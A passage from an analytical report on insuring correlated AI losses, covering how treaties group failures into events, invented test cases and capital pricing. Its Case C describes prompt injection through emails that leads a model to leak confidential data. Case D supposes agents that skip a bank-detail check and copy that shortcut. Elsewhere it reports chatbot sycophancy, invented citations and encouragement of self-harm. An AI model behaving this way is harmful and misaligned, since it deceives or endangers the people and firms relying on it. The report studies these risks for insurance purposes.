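Trout and colleagues also regard correlated losses as a serious risk, but they are more hopeful about insuring AI. They think firms could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and study accumulation together. They suggest that, in the meantime, insurers exclude kinds of accumulation they can't yet insure, such as losses from a provider's failure. Leung and colleagues doubt that deployers would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst correlated loss.

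The two papers overlap because both draw on Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon. Leung and colleagues develop his warning about correlated AI losses, and he contributed to the Trout report. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial reason to think the problem can be solved.

### Losses so far

No large AI failure has yet settled whether one failure can hit many firms at once. The harms that Trout and colleagues list have grown more serious, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, but they are separate cases. The Zurich and St. Gallen report illustrated shared dependence on technology with the CrowdStrike outage, which, as Cueto notes, was not directly related to AI. Insurers' payouts for that outage are therefore evidence about software in general.

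Claims data are scarce too. Leung and colleagues found that none of the specialist AI policies they examined had a published claims history, and that two of the best-known sellers had been in business for less than two years. In a companion study, they compared the threats that AI policies cover with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate a real person's voice or face, was the most frequent recent threat. Seven insurance products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the study had no recorded incidents of it.

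Public records probably undercount slow failures of every kind, including the similar errors that worry Zurich, because people are more likely to report a fake video call from their chief executive than a model that gets slightly worse each month. Drift may still turn out to be rare.

Leung and colleagues say that a serious failure at a provider would count against their view if it caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage was roughly that test for ordinary software, and insurers coped. But CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its faulty update, whereas a flaw in an AI model could cause losses for months before anyone discovered it.

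## Which AI losses would count as one event

No court seems to have decided how to group insurance claims over an AI failure. Insurers and reinsurers that disagree about the grouping will have to argue from the wording of their contracts and from cases about other kinds of loss, such as hijacked aircraft and closed pubs.

### Published definitions

Insurers have started to define AI, but not an AI event. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, gives a specimen definition that includes any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An insurer could use this definition to decide whether a loss involved AI, but not whether several losses count as one event.

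The cyber insurer Coalition (2024) added an endorsement to its policies that covers an "AI security event", in which AI technology causes a failure of computer systems' security. Coalition has also added AI-specific events to its main policy's definition of a security failure. The 2024 definition would not include a model quoting customers the wrong prices without a security failure.

Chubb defines a widespread cyber event as one that occurs through a single act, and Chubb (2021) classifies every cyber incident as either widespread or limited-impact. A faulty update fits "single act" well, but a bias that developed over months of training does not. Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026) allows "any available evidence" on whether an event is widespread, which leaves much room for dispute.

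In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort AI losses into six "event families" for the modelling company CyberCube. Each family groups similar scenarios, so two losses in one family may still be separate events. Leung and colleagues found no publicly described product that covered losses from one model failure across many policyholders. They suggest reinsurers could pay for claims tied to a named incident at a provider. But there is no agreed way to recognise such an incident, and an outage or a withdrawn update may not match what insurers lose. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe a report's forecast that insurers will strengthen their aggregation clauses to deal with flaws in shared AI platforms.

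### Which moment is the event?

A provider trains a model, releases it and later updates it. Deployers adopt the model, and it produces outputs, perhaps thousands a day. Any of these steps could be the event. When a biased hiring model harms applicants at 600 employers, there is one event if the court chooses the release, 600 if it chooses each employer's adoption of the model, and one for every rejected applicant if it chooses the outputs.

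After *Sky*, a training decision can be an event if somebody can show who made it and when. But training involves many choices by many people, and biased data may get in without anyone deciding to include it. A trained model also causes no harm until the provider releases it. A judge who followed Rix in preferring the nearer and more relevant cause would probably treat the release as the event.

A release or an update comes before the losses and has a date, often an exact time. The reinsurer's best answer is that each firm's adoption of the new version is a closer cause of its losses. This argument is weak if the provider changes the model for everybody overnight, but good if firms test each version and choose when to switch. One firm could then have refused without affecting the rest, much as any one of the September 11 hijackings could have failed.

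Treating each output as a separate event would leave an aggregation clause with little to group, but it is sometimes right. Allianz's *AI Risk* points out that even properly designed and installed AI systems make errors. If 600 firms each suffer from an ordinary mistake by the same model in the same year, they have only a supplier in common. The output may also trigger the cover. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy from the specialist seller Testudo for losses from errors "arising from AI outputs". The parties to such a policy could still group claims by an earlier cause, such as the update that produced the bad outputs.

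An official order would be the easiest event to identify. Laux and colleagues report that Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 three days after releasing it in June 2026, because the American government forced a shutdown. Deployers that lost income from the withdrawal would be in much the same position as the nurseries that closed on a single day in March 2020.

### The terms used in the five cases

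The five cases below and their figures are invented. In each, 600 firms lose $1m apiece and one insurer pays them all. The insurer has the treaty from the earlier 600-firm example ($200m above $50m per event, with two reinstatements), which pays $200m if the losses are one event and nothing if each loss is a separate event.

The 168-hour limit works like the one in Covéa's treaty. The named-peril version of the treaty covers only malware, unauthorised access to computers, and outages at technology providers.

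### Case A: a faulty update

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an AI provider releases an update that makes its model misread dates. It withdraws the update 30 hours later. By then, some firms using the model have charged customers twice and others have cancelled valid orders.

An English court would probably treat these losses as one event. The insurer would argue that one release caused all the losses, as in the CrowdStrike outage. The distance between the firms wouldn't matter, since Butcher treated one government decision as a single occurrence for 760 pubs. The reinsurer would reply that charging twice and cancelling orders are different mistakes, and that each depended on the firm's own software. But the losses don't have to be alike, since Waksman grouped Wimbledon with horse trials and a business conference.

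The reinsurer might do better by disputing individual losses. Suppose the model normally misreads one date in a hundred, but misread five in a hundred during those 30 hours. A fifth of those errors would have happened without the update. Waksman examined the cause of each cancelled conference, and a reinsurer could demand the same scrutiny of each firm's loss. A firm whose error rate had risen fivefold could probably show that the update caused most of its loss, but a firm with only two or three errors might not be able to.

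The answer is the same under an originating-cause clause. It is also the same under a 168-hour limit for losses that first arise during the 30 hours, including their later effects. If the model got a delivery schedule wrong on the Tuesday but nobody used it until a month later, the resulting loss might fall outside that limit. The named-peril treaty pays nothing, because nobody broke in and the service never stopped.

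### Case B: a hiring model biased since release

In a hypothetical case, a hiring model has underrated older applicants since its release. Over 18 months, 600 employers use it and turn away thousands of people, who sue. The real lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, which Laux and colleagues cite, also alleges age discrimination through AI used in hiring.

To establish one event, the insurer would point to the release and cite *Sky*, where one design decision led to damage across a whole roof. But that decision concerned a single building, whereas here the employers adopted the model on different dates and each rejection concerned a different person. The bias itself is a continuing state of affairs. New York's highest court split the General Electric asbestos claims for similar reasons. The insurer would also have difficulty if a court allowed the informed observer only early knowledge, as Butcher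 did in *Stonegate*, because an observer in an employer's position would have seen only ordinary rejections.

I think the reinsurer would win if the treaty says "event", though I'm less confident of that than I would have been before *Sky*. It should lose if the treaty says "originating cause", because the bias helps explain each unfair rejection, much as poor training explained the bad pension advice in *Countrywide*. The treaty would then pay $200m.

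A 168-hour limit would eliminate all of that. If the losses begin evenly over 78 weeks, only about $7.7m falls in any one week. The insurer could not save the claim by treating later rejections as effects of the first, because each applicant has suffered a separate loss, whereas each nursery closed only once. There has also been no named peril.

### Case C: unrelated attackers and one flaw

A researcher publishes a flaw in a model that many firms use to read email. The flaw lets anyone make the model send out confidential data by hiding instructions in an email, a technique called prompt injection. Over the next five months, 40 unrelated gangs use the flaw against 600 firms.

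The case for one event is weak because the gangs had different aims and acted at different times, and publishing the flaw harmed nobody until one of them used it. The flaw more plausibly counts as an originating cause, like the poor security at the port of Sunderland. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the insurer also has an advantage it would lack with Log4j. Only the provider can repair the model, so the reinsurer can't easily blame each firm for failing to install a fix.

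Suppose the gangs attack 150 firms in the first week and the rest at an even pace afterwards. An originating-cause clause with a 168-hour limit would treat the first 150 attacks as one event, and the treaty would pay $100m. Losses from the later attacks would not reach the deductible in any week.

This is the only one of the five cases likely to involve a named peril, though Leung and colleagues note that insurers may dispute whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access. Even if it does, forty gangs can produce many occurrences of the same peril. Rix wrote in the Kuwait Airways case, in a passage the High Court quoted in *WRBC*, that "an occurrence is not the same thing as a peril".

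### Case D: agents that copy a shortcut

An agent at one firm finds that it can process invoices faster by skipping a check on the supplier's bank details, and posts the method in a public code repository. Agents at 599 other firms copy the method, some from the original post and others from copies, and the firms pay false invoices. The number of newly affected firms each week is 10, 20, 40, 80, 150 and 300.

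The losses look like one event because the posting happened at a particular time and place, and the method then spread without any person deciding to spread it, as NotPetya did. But an agent in the sixth week may have copied the method from a copy of a copy. The reinsurer would quote Rix on "the causes of causes" and note that the UK Supreme Court treated each patient's COVID-19 as a separate occurrence.

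Whether the losses count as one event may depend on whether a court treats each agent's copying as a fresh choice. Vaid's experiments support both views, since nearly all the agents in the first one copied an accepted cheat, but a different model never did. Malware is the better comparison if copying is nearly automatic, but if many agents refuse, each one that copies looks more like a separate hijacker. No court has decided a similar case.

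The insurer has a stronger argument under an originating-cause clause, because the judge in *American Centennial* thought that a mistake people had reached through discussion might have a single cause. A treaty that grouped losses by "catastrophe" could also suit this case, since Foxton accepted an outbreak that had spread over weeks as one.

The 168-hour limit increases the recovery if the insurer can claim for consecutive weeks. The insurer then recovers $30m for the fourth week, $100m for the fifth and $200m for the sixth, a total of $330m, compared with $200m if all the losses form one event with no time limit. The named-peril treaty probably pays nothing, because nobody wrote the shortcut to do harm. Laux and colleagues warn that AI blurs the line between malicious and accidental acts, on which many cyber policies depend.

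### Case E: different providers, the same error

Suppose five providers each serve 120 firms, and their models all misread the same new tax rule. All 600 firms file wrong returns in the week of the deadline.

Although the losses share a rule, a date and a wrong answer, the providers made their mistakes separately, like the three underwriters in *Cox*. Similarity was also not enough to group the two holiday developments in *Woodman*. The shared deadline explains only when the firms lost money. In a real case, reported in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026), parents sued Google after their 13-year-old daughter had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI. OpenAI faces similar allegations, but it would be odd to call the two companies' chatbots one event.

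They would not normally share an originating cause either. The insurer's best hope would be to trace the error to a common source, such as a web page that explained the rule wrongly and that all five providers had used in training. Such a page would resemble a training course that gave every salesman the same bad advice, but the link would be very hard to prove.

The insurer may not want to prove that the losses had a single cause, because the treaty would then pay only $200m. If each provider's mistake is a separate cause, there are five losses of $120m, and the treaty pays $70m for each, or $350m in total.

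All the returns fall within 168 hours, but an hours clause normally limits a group of losses that something else has already united, and no named peril has occurred here. In *Sky*, the insurers relied on a clause that treated certain losses within 72 hours as one event. Popplewell gave it little weight because it had been copied from catastrophe reinsurance and its language had not been adapted. Parties who copy a 168-hour clause from a hurricane treaty into an AI treaty may have the same trouble.

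| Invented case | One event? | One originating cause? | Effect of a 168-hour limit | Named cyber peril? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty update | Probably | Yes | Little | No | Close to decided cases |
| B: biased hiring model | Probably not | Yes | Removes the recovery | No | Cause: close to decided cases. Event: less certain since *Sky* |
| C: unrelated attackers | No | Probably | Leaves only the first rush of attacks | Probably | Event: close to decided cases. Cause: partly conjecture |
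| D: copied shortcut | Unclear | Probably | May increase the recovery | Probably not | Mostly conjecture |
| E: same error, different providers | No | No, unless they share a source | None | No | Close to decided cases, except on a shared source |

### Does human review break the link?

In most of these cases, an employee could have checked the output before anyone relied on it. Laux and colleagues give the example of Deloitte's staff in Australia, who sent the government a report containing citations that an AI model had invented. The firm refunded part of its fee. Air Canada's chatbot, however, wrongly offered a customer a refund without an employee reviewing the message first, and the airline had to honour the offer.

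A reinsurer could argue that the employee's approval caused the loss, rather than the faulty update. The COVID-19 cases suggest that this argument would usually fail. Organisers decided to cancel each of the conferences in *WRBC*, and customers decided whether to follow the advice to avoid pubs, yet the judges treated the government measures as the events. A human decision doesn't break the causal link if the event was a significant reason for the decision.

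The comparison is imperfect because organisers who cancelled were doing what the government wanted, while a reviewer who approves a wrong output has failed at the job. If a firm ignored a warning from the provider, or approved something plainly absurd, its own neglect might be the nearer and more relevant cause. But that would remove only that firm's loss from the group, and the other 599 could still count as one event.

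It is harder to treat an AI model's release as the event when somebody else's deliberate act led to the loss. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over Claim That ChatGPT Drafted Lethal NC Poisoning Plan* (2026) reports a suit by James Gates, who says he began to suspect a poisoning plot when he found a handwritten list of substances and doses. If a court had to identify the event in that case, it would surely choose the alleged poisoning over the release of ChatGPT.

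### New versions of the same model

Suppose the provider in Case B replaces its hiring model every six months, and three successive versions have the same bias, each causing losses at 200 employers. Under an originating-cause clause, the treaty pays $200m if the three versions count as one cause and $450m if they count as three. The insurer would therefore argue that each version was a new cause, while the reinsurer would argue that the versions did not differ in any important way.

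Butcher's rulings on lockdown measures are the nearest guide. In *Greggs*, he did not count continued or relaxed restrictions as new events. By analogy, a model version that keeps the old bias, or reduces it without removing it, would not be a new event. A version that made the bias much worse, or added a second fault, would be more like the successive measures in *Stonegate*, which he counted separately.

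Butcher also accepted in *Greggs*, as the High Court noted in *WRBC*, that two measures might not be separate occurrences if an observer would readily see that nobody could tell apart the losses from each. That argument would be harder to make if the employer recorded which version assessed each applicant.

The analogy is weakest for late adopters. The advice of 16 March 2020 applied to everyone in England at once, but an employer that started with the third version never used the first, so the first release could hardly be the event that caused its losses. Those losses could still share an originating cause with other employers' losses if all three versions inherited the bias from the same data.

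### The provider's policy and the deployers' reinsurance

The number of events can also depend on whose contract it is, because the informed observer stands in the position of the insured. A provider that sends out one bad update and receives 600 claims can point to the update as an obvious single event. A deployer may know only about its own mistakes, but it can still face many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leaving one manufacturer with thousands of identical claims.

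The reinsurer of the deployers' insurer has to look across all 600 policies. If "the insured" means the insurer that bought the treaty, as Field's ruling in *Aioi* suggests, the observer would probably see one update that affected a whole portfolio. On William's reading, the observer stands in the position of each deployer, so the losses look more separate.

The deployers' policies may cover their own negligence, such as failing to check what the model produced. Claims for that negligence could still be grouped by the provider's update, just as the claims in *Simmonds* were grouped by the attacks despite the Port Authority's alleged negligence. A court applying New York's test might not group them, and might even split the claims against the provider, as happened with the claims against General Electric.

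So one failure can correctly count as one loss under the provider's policy and as 600 under the treaty, because the parties chose different words. In Case B, a provider whose policy groups claims by originating cause would pay one deductible and have one limit. The deployers' insurer, whose treaty groups losses by "event", might recover nothing.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI already faces many claims over one family of products. In 2025, families began suing it over deaths. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued it in courts across the country (Jones, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*). The states coordinated their suits, shared lawyers and used long identical passages, but filed separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, and *Texas Attorney General Sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff,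 2026) reports that Texas followed. On the same day as the eight states, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits, after a dozen earlier ones. California courts are handling many of those earlier suits together.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of events. Eight nearly identical complaints may concern the same conduct, and one complaint can contain several unrelated grievances. The states, for example, allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Courts can save time by handling cases together, but that doesn't determine how an insurance policy groups them.

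Some of the claims are easy to group. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports several suits arguing that OpenAI could have prevented one mass shooting. An English court would very probably treat the shooting as the event, however many families sued. It is easy to separate those claims from the suit reported in Jones's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (2026), which concerns a different kind of harm. Those attacks are also hard to connect with a teenager's conversations, except through OpenAI itself.

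If OpenAI, as the policyholder, could itself be the unifying factor, every claim against it in the year would form one group, and a limit per cause would become a limit for the year. An insurer might cite *Spire* in support, because Lady Justice Andrews accepted the surgeon Ian Paterson as a unifying factor there, but Paterson was only one of the many people whose work could make the policyholder, Spire, liable.

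The injury claims are the difficult ones. Tech Justice Law (2026) says three of its new suits involve the death of a 15-year-old and harm to mental health. Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* considers how general liability policies might apply to such claims, including damages for wrongful death, medical treatment and lost wages. The people harmed had separate conversations at different times, so each person's injury would probably count separately under an English "event" clause or New York's test.

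Under an originating-cause clause, the insurer could point to the alleged sycophancy of some models, their tendency to flatter and agree with users. This is specific enough to explain why a chatbot might encourage a delusion, but it wouldn't explain the data collection, and probably not the tax advice. The states' main allegation, that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, might connect their own suits, but not the injury of someone who never heard those claims. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. That could cover nearly all the losses, so it looks more like the "poor initial design" that a judge found too vague in *Cultural Foundation*.

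A provider in this position may not know whether it would recover more if its claims counted as one event or as separate events. Suppose it faces 20 injury claims under a policy with a per-event deductible of $5m, a per-event limit of $100m and no annual limit. If each claim costs $15m, the policy pays $200m if the claims are separate events and $100m if they are one event. If each claim costs $4m, the policy pays nothing if they are separate events and $75m if they are one event.

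## What correlated AI losses cost to insure

An insurer must set its premium before any harm occurs, and so before anyone can argue about how many events there were. Part of the premium pays for the claims the insurer expects in an average year, and part pays for keeping enough money available for a very bad year. When many customers depend on one AI provider, keeping that money available can cost several times as much as the expected claims.

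### Why independent losses are predictable in bulk

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1m loss in any year. It expects ten losses a year, totaling $10m. If the losses are independent, meaning one firm's loss doesn't make another's more likely, good luck at some firms tends to offset bad luck at others. The insurer will have between seven and thirteen losses in about three years out of four, and more than 19 in fewer than one year in 200.

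Statisticians measure this spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the expected result. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in dollars and easier to interpret. Write n for the number of policies, σ² for the variance of one policy's loss, and ρ for the correlation between any two policies, which is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses that always occur together. The variance of the total loss, S, is the sum of the policies' own variances plus a term, ρσ², for each policy paired with each other policy. There are n(n − 1) of those terms, so:

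Var(S) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, with losses in millions of dollars. If ρ is 0, the variance of the total is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about $3.1m. If ρ is 0.05, the variance is about 50 times larger and the standard deviation is $22.5m. The expected loss is $10m either way. Even a correlation as small as 0.05 has a large effect because the formula counts it 999,000 times.

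Selling more policies makes an insurer's total losses much more predictable only if the losses are independent. When an insurer sells 100,000 policies instead of 1,000, the standard deviation of its total losses falls from 31% of the expected total to 3% if losses are independent, but only from 225% to 223% if the correlation between losses is 0.05.

### Why one correlation figure misleads

The formula gives the size of the spread but not its shape. *Insurance portfolio simulation with a quantum circuit* (2026) notes that home and motor losses may have only a modest correlation on average, yet a hurricane or hailstorm damages houses and cars together. AI losses could follow the same pattern, with years of unrelated mistakes and then one failure that hits most of a provider's customers.

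The table compares five invented portfolios of 1,000 policies. Each has an expected loss of $10m, and any part of that not caused by the shared failure comes from independent losses. The 1-in-200-year loss is the amount that a year's losses have at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding. Under European solvency rules, that standard determines how much money an insurer must hold.

| Shared failure | Standard deviation | 1-in-200-year loss | Yearly cost of holding that sum at 8% |
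|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.1m | $19m | $1.5m |
| Once in 10 years, hits 75 firms | $22.5m | $80m | $6.4m |
| Once in 150 years, hits 275 firms | $22.5m | $280m | $22m |
| Once in 150 years, hits 600 firms | $49m | $600m | $48m |
| Once in 250 years, hits all 1,000 firms | $63m | $15m | $1.2m |

The portfolio with failures that hit 75 firms and the one with failures that hit 275 both have an average correlation of about 0.05, but one needs more than three times as much money as the other.

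When the failure hits 600 firms, it accounts for $4m of the expected loss (600 losses of $1m, divided by 150 years), and ordinary mistakes account for the other $6m. The chance of the failure in any year is about 0.67%. Because that is more than 0.5%, the insurer needs about $600m to be able to pay for it.

The investors who supply that money want a return on it. At an illustrative 8%, that return is $48m a year, nearly five times the expected claims. Shared equally among the policies, it adds $48,000 to the $10,000 per policy needed for expected claims. If there were no risk of a shared failure, it would add about $1,500.

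A flaw in the 1-in-200 standard is that it lets an insurer ignore the failure that hits every firm, because the yearly chance of that failure is 0.4%, less than 1 in 200. The insurer can hold just $15m, although the failure would cost $1bn. Some regulators instead use tail value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst years. Over the worst 0.5% of years, that average is about $800m for the failure that hits all 1,000 firms and $600m for the one that hits 600, which seems a more sensible ranking.

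Selling more policies doesn't eliminate the risk from a shared failure. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this risk in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. Let q be the yearly chance of the failure, and let a and b be the expected loss per policy in years with and without it. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches q(1 − q)(a − b)². If the failure hits 60% of firms once in 150 years, the standard deviation of that average never falls below about $49,000.

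### Pooling with unrelated risks

The $48m is for an insurer that covers nothing else. Suppose the insurer also has a storm portfolio of the same size and shape, with a 1-in-150-year storm that costs $600m. The chance of the storm and the AI failure in the same year is 1 in 22,500. The insurer can meet the 1-in-200 standard for both portfolios by holding just over $600m, so premiums from each need to cover only half the cost of that capital, about $24m a year.

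If the insurer holds ten such portfolios, all unrelated, it needs about $670m in total. The AI portfolio's share of the cost falls to $5.4m, or $5,400 per policy. Reinsurers earn much of their income this way, by holding one pool of money against storms, earthquakes and other disasters that rarely coincide.

How much an insurer should charge for a policy therefore depends on what else it covers. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about electricity networks, where one disturbance can harm many customers. A reinsurer with little AI business could charge less for the same AI portfolio than an insurer that already has a lot.

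Leung and colleagues doubt that deployers would pay enough, which is convincing for an insurer that holds all the capital for AI alone, but less so for one that pools widely. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra to have their policies explicitly cover AI risks. In the example, a 10% increase would cover the pooled price of about $15,400 for a firm that already pays $154,000 for insurance, but a firm would need to be paying $580,000 already for the same increase to cover the stand-alone price of $58,000.

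Pooling works only if the other risks are unrelated. One faulty model could lead to claims under an insurer's cyber, professional liability and employment policies, which the insurer may treat as separate portfolios. *Insurance portfolio simulation with a quantum circuit* notes that large natural disasters can cause claims and depress asset values at the same time. An AI provider's failure could do the same to an insurer that owns shares in AI companies.

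### How to build an accumulation model

Insurers use accumulation models to estimate how much one failure could cost them across all their policies. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) sets out such a model for cloud outages, which the European insurance regulator has named as a key scenario for testing cyber insurers. Much of the model would also work for failures at AI providers.

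The modeller starts by mapping each customer to its providers. A firm might run 70% of its cloud-dependent business on one provider and 30% on another. This mapping is hard to do for AI. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan may show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for, and that questionnaire answers soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage data directly from providers, including which version of a model each customer runs.

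The next step is to specify the scenarios, each with a probability, a duration and a list of affected firms. In Lopez and Nkameni's stressed case, a failure hits every user of a provider at once. Scenarios can also be legal. Trout and colleagues point out that a single appeal court ruling could make AI developers or deployers liable for more kinds of harm, which would raise the expected claims of thousands of otherwise unrelated firms.

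The modeller then estimates each firm's loss. Lopez and Nkameni divide an outage into three periods: a full loss until the firm's backup starts, a reduced loss until the service returns, and a recovery in which the loss shrinks steadily to nothing. Let T be the length of the outage, U the time before the backup starts, V the recovery time, all in days, and r the share of the loss that remains once the backup is running. If the backup starts before the outage ends:

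loss = daily loss × (U + r(T − U) + rV/2)

A rule of thumb from Lloyd's treats a day's interruption as 1/365 of annual sales, which is $200,000 for a firm with annual sales of $73m. If an outage lasts three days and sales then take two days to recover, the firm loses the equivalent of four days' sales, or $800,000. A backup that starts after one day and leaves 40% of the loss from then on reduces the total to 2.2 days' sales, or $440,000.

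Backups can fail along with the main service. When a data centre owned by the French company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers lost their backups because these were stored in the same building. According to Trout and colleagues, most developers of AI applications keep a second provider ready, which should shorten U. But three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, so a firm's main model and its substitute may both depend on the same cloud company.

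Finally, the modeller applies the contract terms. If the firm's policy has a twelve-hour waiting period, it doesn't cover the first $100,000 of the firm's $440,000 loss. If the policy also has a $250,000 limit, the insurer pays $250,000 of the remaining $340,000. The modeller repeats the calculation for every customer and adds up the results, then does the same for thousands of simulated years.

Limits cap how much each firm can claim, but many firms can still claim at once. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of 10,000 software subscriptions, each with a usage cap. Mixing light and heavy users raised the average cost in the worst 1% of cases by only 2% to 4%, because the cap stopped the heaviest users from costing much more. These caps would give much less protection against a fault that pushed all 10,000 accounts to their caps together.

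The outage formula doesn't suit a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. For that, a modeller needs to know how many extra errors the model makes, how many of them employees catch, and what each uncaught error costs. Suppose a faulty update adds 80 errors a day at one firm, employees catch half of them, and each uncaught error costs $50. The firm loses $20,000 if somebody notices the fault after ten days and $180,000 if it takes 90. Nobody has good data on how long a subtle fault lasts.

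An insurer can also use the model to choose customers. Lopez and Nkameni recommend balancing a portfolio across providers. Suppose each of three providers has an independent 1-in-150-year failure that costs each of its customers $1m. If 600 of the insurer's 1,000 customers depend on one provider and 200 on each of the others, the 1-in-200-year loss is about $600m. With equal shares it falls to about $340m, although the expected loss is the same. If capital costs 8% a year, the insurer saves about $21m a year by holding less of it. The saving is much smaller if the providers' AI models make the same mistakes.

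### How the event definition enters the price

An excess-of-loss treaty pays by the event, so pricing one takes more than a model of losses at individual firms. The modeller has to group the losses in each simulated year into events, as the treaty's wording defines them, then apply the deductible and limit to each event.

The treaty from the 600-firm example pays up to $200m above $50m per event. The table prices it for three invented failures, each costing an insurer $600m. The biased hiring model resembles Case B in the previous section, where an "event" wording probably wouldn't group the losses. Here the reinsurer estimates that the insurer has a 25% chance of winning the argument that the losses are one event, and assumes that it will owe nothing if the insurer loses. The named-peril wording covers only outages and attacks.

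| Failure | Yearly chance | Originating cause | Event | Named perils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 1 in 150 | $200m | $200m | $0 |
| Biased hiring model | 1 in 100 | $200m | $50m on average | $0 |
| Outage at a provider | 1 in 150 | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| **Expected payment per year** | | **$4.7m** | **$3.2m** | **$1.3m** |

The expected payment is three and a half times as high under the originating-cause wording as under the named-peril wording, although the chance and cost of each failure are the same. Legal uncertainty also adds to the cost of insurance, because a court could rule that a model's release was the event that caused such losses. That would raise the expected payment under the "event" wording by $1.5m, to match the originating-cause wording.

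For a reinsurer with no other business, the capital charge is the same under all three wordings. The chance of a $200m payment is above 0.5% a year under each, so the reinsurer needs $200m of capital, which costs $16m a year. Removing the biased hiring model from the cover does not reduce this charge, so a narrower definition makes a fairly small difference to the total price. The difference is much larger for a reinsurer that pools widely, because its capital charge is small and its price mostly covers expected payments.

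### Published scenarios and models

Few published AI scenarios include a dollar estimate of an insurer's loss across its portfolio. Trout and colleagues want each scenario to define the event and estimate the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss, as cyber insurers already do. Their own largest figure is for lost economic output, not just insurers' losses. They suggest that a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could reduce output by several trillion dollars, assuming it triggers a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism after September 11.

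In September, CyberCube (2026) announced six event families that Laux and colleagues defined for it. An insurer can use them to work out which of its policies might respond to a failure, but they don't include probabilities or losses.

In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members to judge 65 scenarios in which AI causes an insured loss. It received 144 responses, almost all from underwriters, and published results for the four scenarios that drew the most responses. In one, AI gives bad advice to a professional firm's clients, and 58% of respondents thought the loss might reach the full policy limit. In another, AI causes a system failure. A quarter of respondents thought that loss might reach the full limit, while more than a third expected it to be about 15% of the limit. No scenario had more than 19 responses, and the published questions cover the size of a single loss but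 not how many customers might suffer one at the same time.

Academic models can estimate the cost of insuring correlated AI losses only by assuming many of their inputs. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms that decide whether to adopt AI and buy insurance. The simulated insurer bases its premium on the expected loss, expenses and a charge for stressed conditions, and also applies a factor of 2.56 for extreme losses. That factor comes from an assumed multiplier of 12 with an assumed weight of 13%.

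Xu and colleagues price the risk of each task using the record of an agent's actions and the value of what the agent could damage. On a synthetic portfolio, charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average pricing error of $17,700 per task, and their method reduced this to $569. But they generated the losses with their own rules, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would predict real claims. Human experts accepted 295 of 300 loss estimates from those rules, which suggests the rules are reasonable, but experts can share a mistaken view of what goes wrong. Xu and colleagues also accept that their method can't remove the risk of a shared failure, which they would leave to limits, exclusions, reinsurance or the state.

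Cyber insurers have more experience with scenarios, but their models may not transfer well to AI. According to Insurance Times (2026), a CyberCube report in April found that insurers treat AI threats as a multiplier on existing cyber risk. A multiplier can miss the main problem, which is that many firms can suffer losses at once. If AI raised each firm's independent chance of a loss from 1% to 1.2%, the 1-in-200-year loss in the opening example would rise from $19m to about $22m. A shared provider failure would raise it to about $600m.

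### Can tests replace a loss history?

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have few for AI. According to The Royal Gazette, Freddie Scarratt of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re told a conference panel that an insurer could either study lawsuits to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are, or connect to its customers' AI systems and stress-test them.

Trout and colleagues favour testing. They would estimate how often a system fails by running it under realistic conditions, and how severe its failures could be by having experts attack it. The results would serve as "quasi-actuarial data", and the insurer would then adjust for the customer's usage, safeguards and industry, and for accumulation. Tests have the advantage of measuring the current version of the customer's own system, whereas claims data give an industry average and may concern a model that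 nobody uses any more.

Insurers have managed with little data before. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers rated accident risk remarkably accurately by the 1970s, helped by engineers who inspected each site. But while insurers can learn about a reactor they cover by inspecting it, they learn less from testing a deployer's product about the failure they have most reason to fear, which would start at the provider and hit hundreds of deployers.

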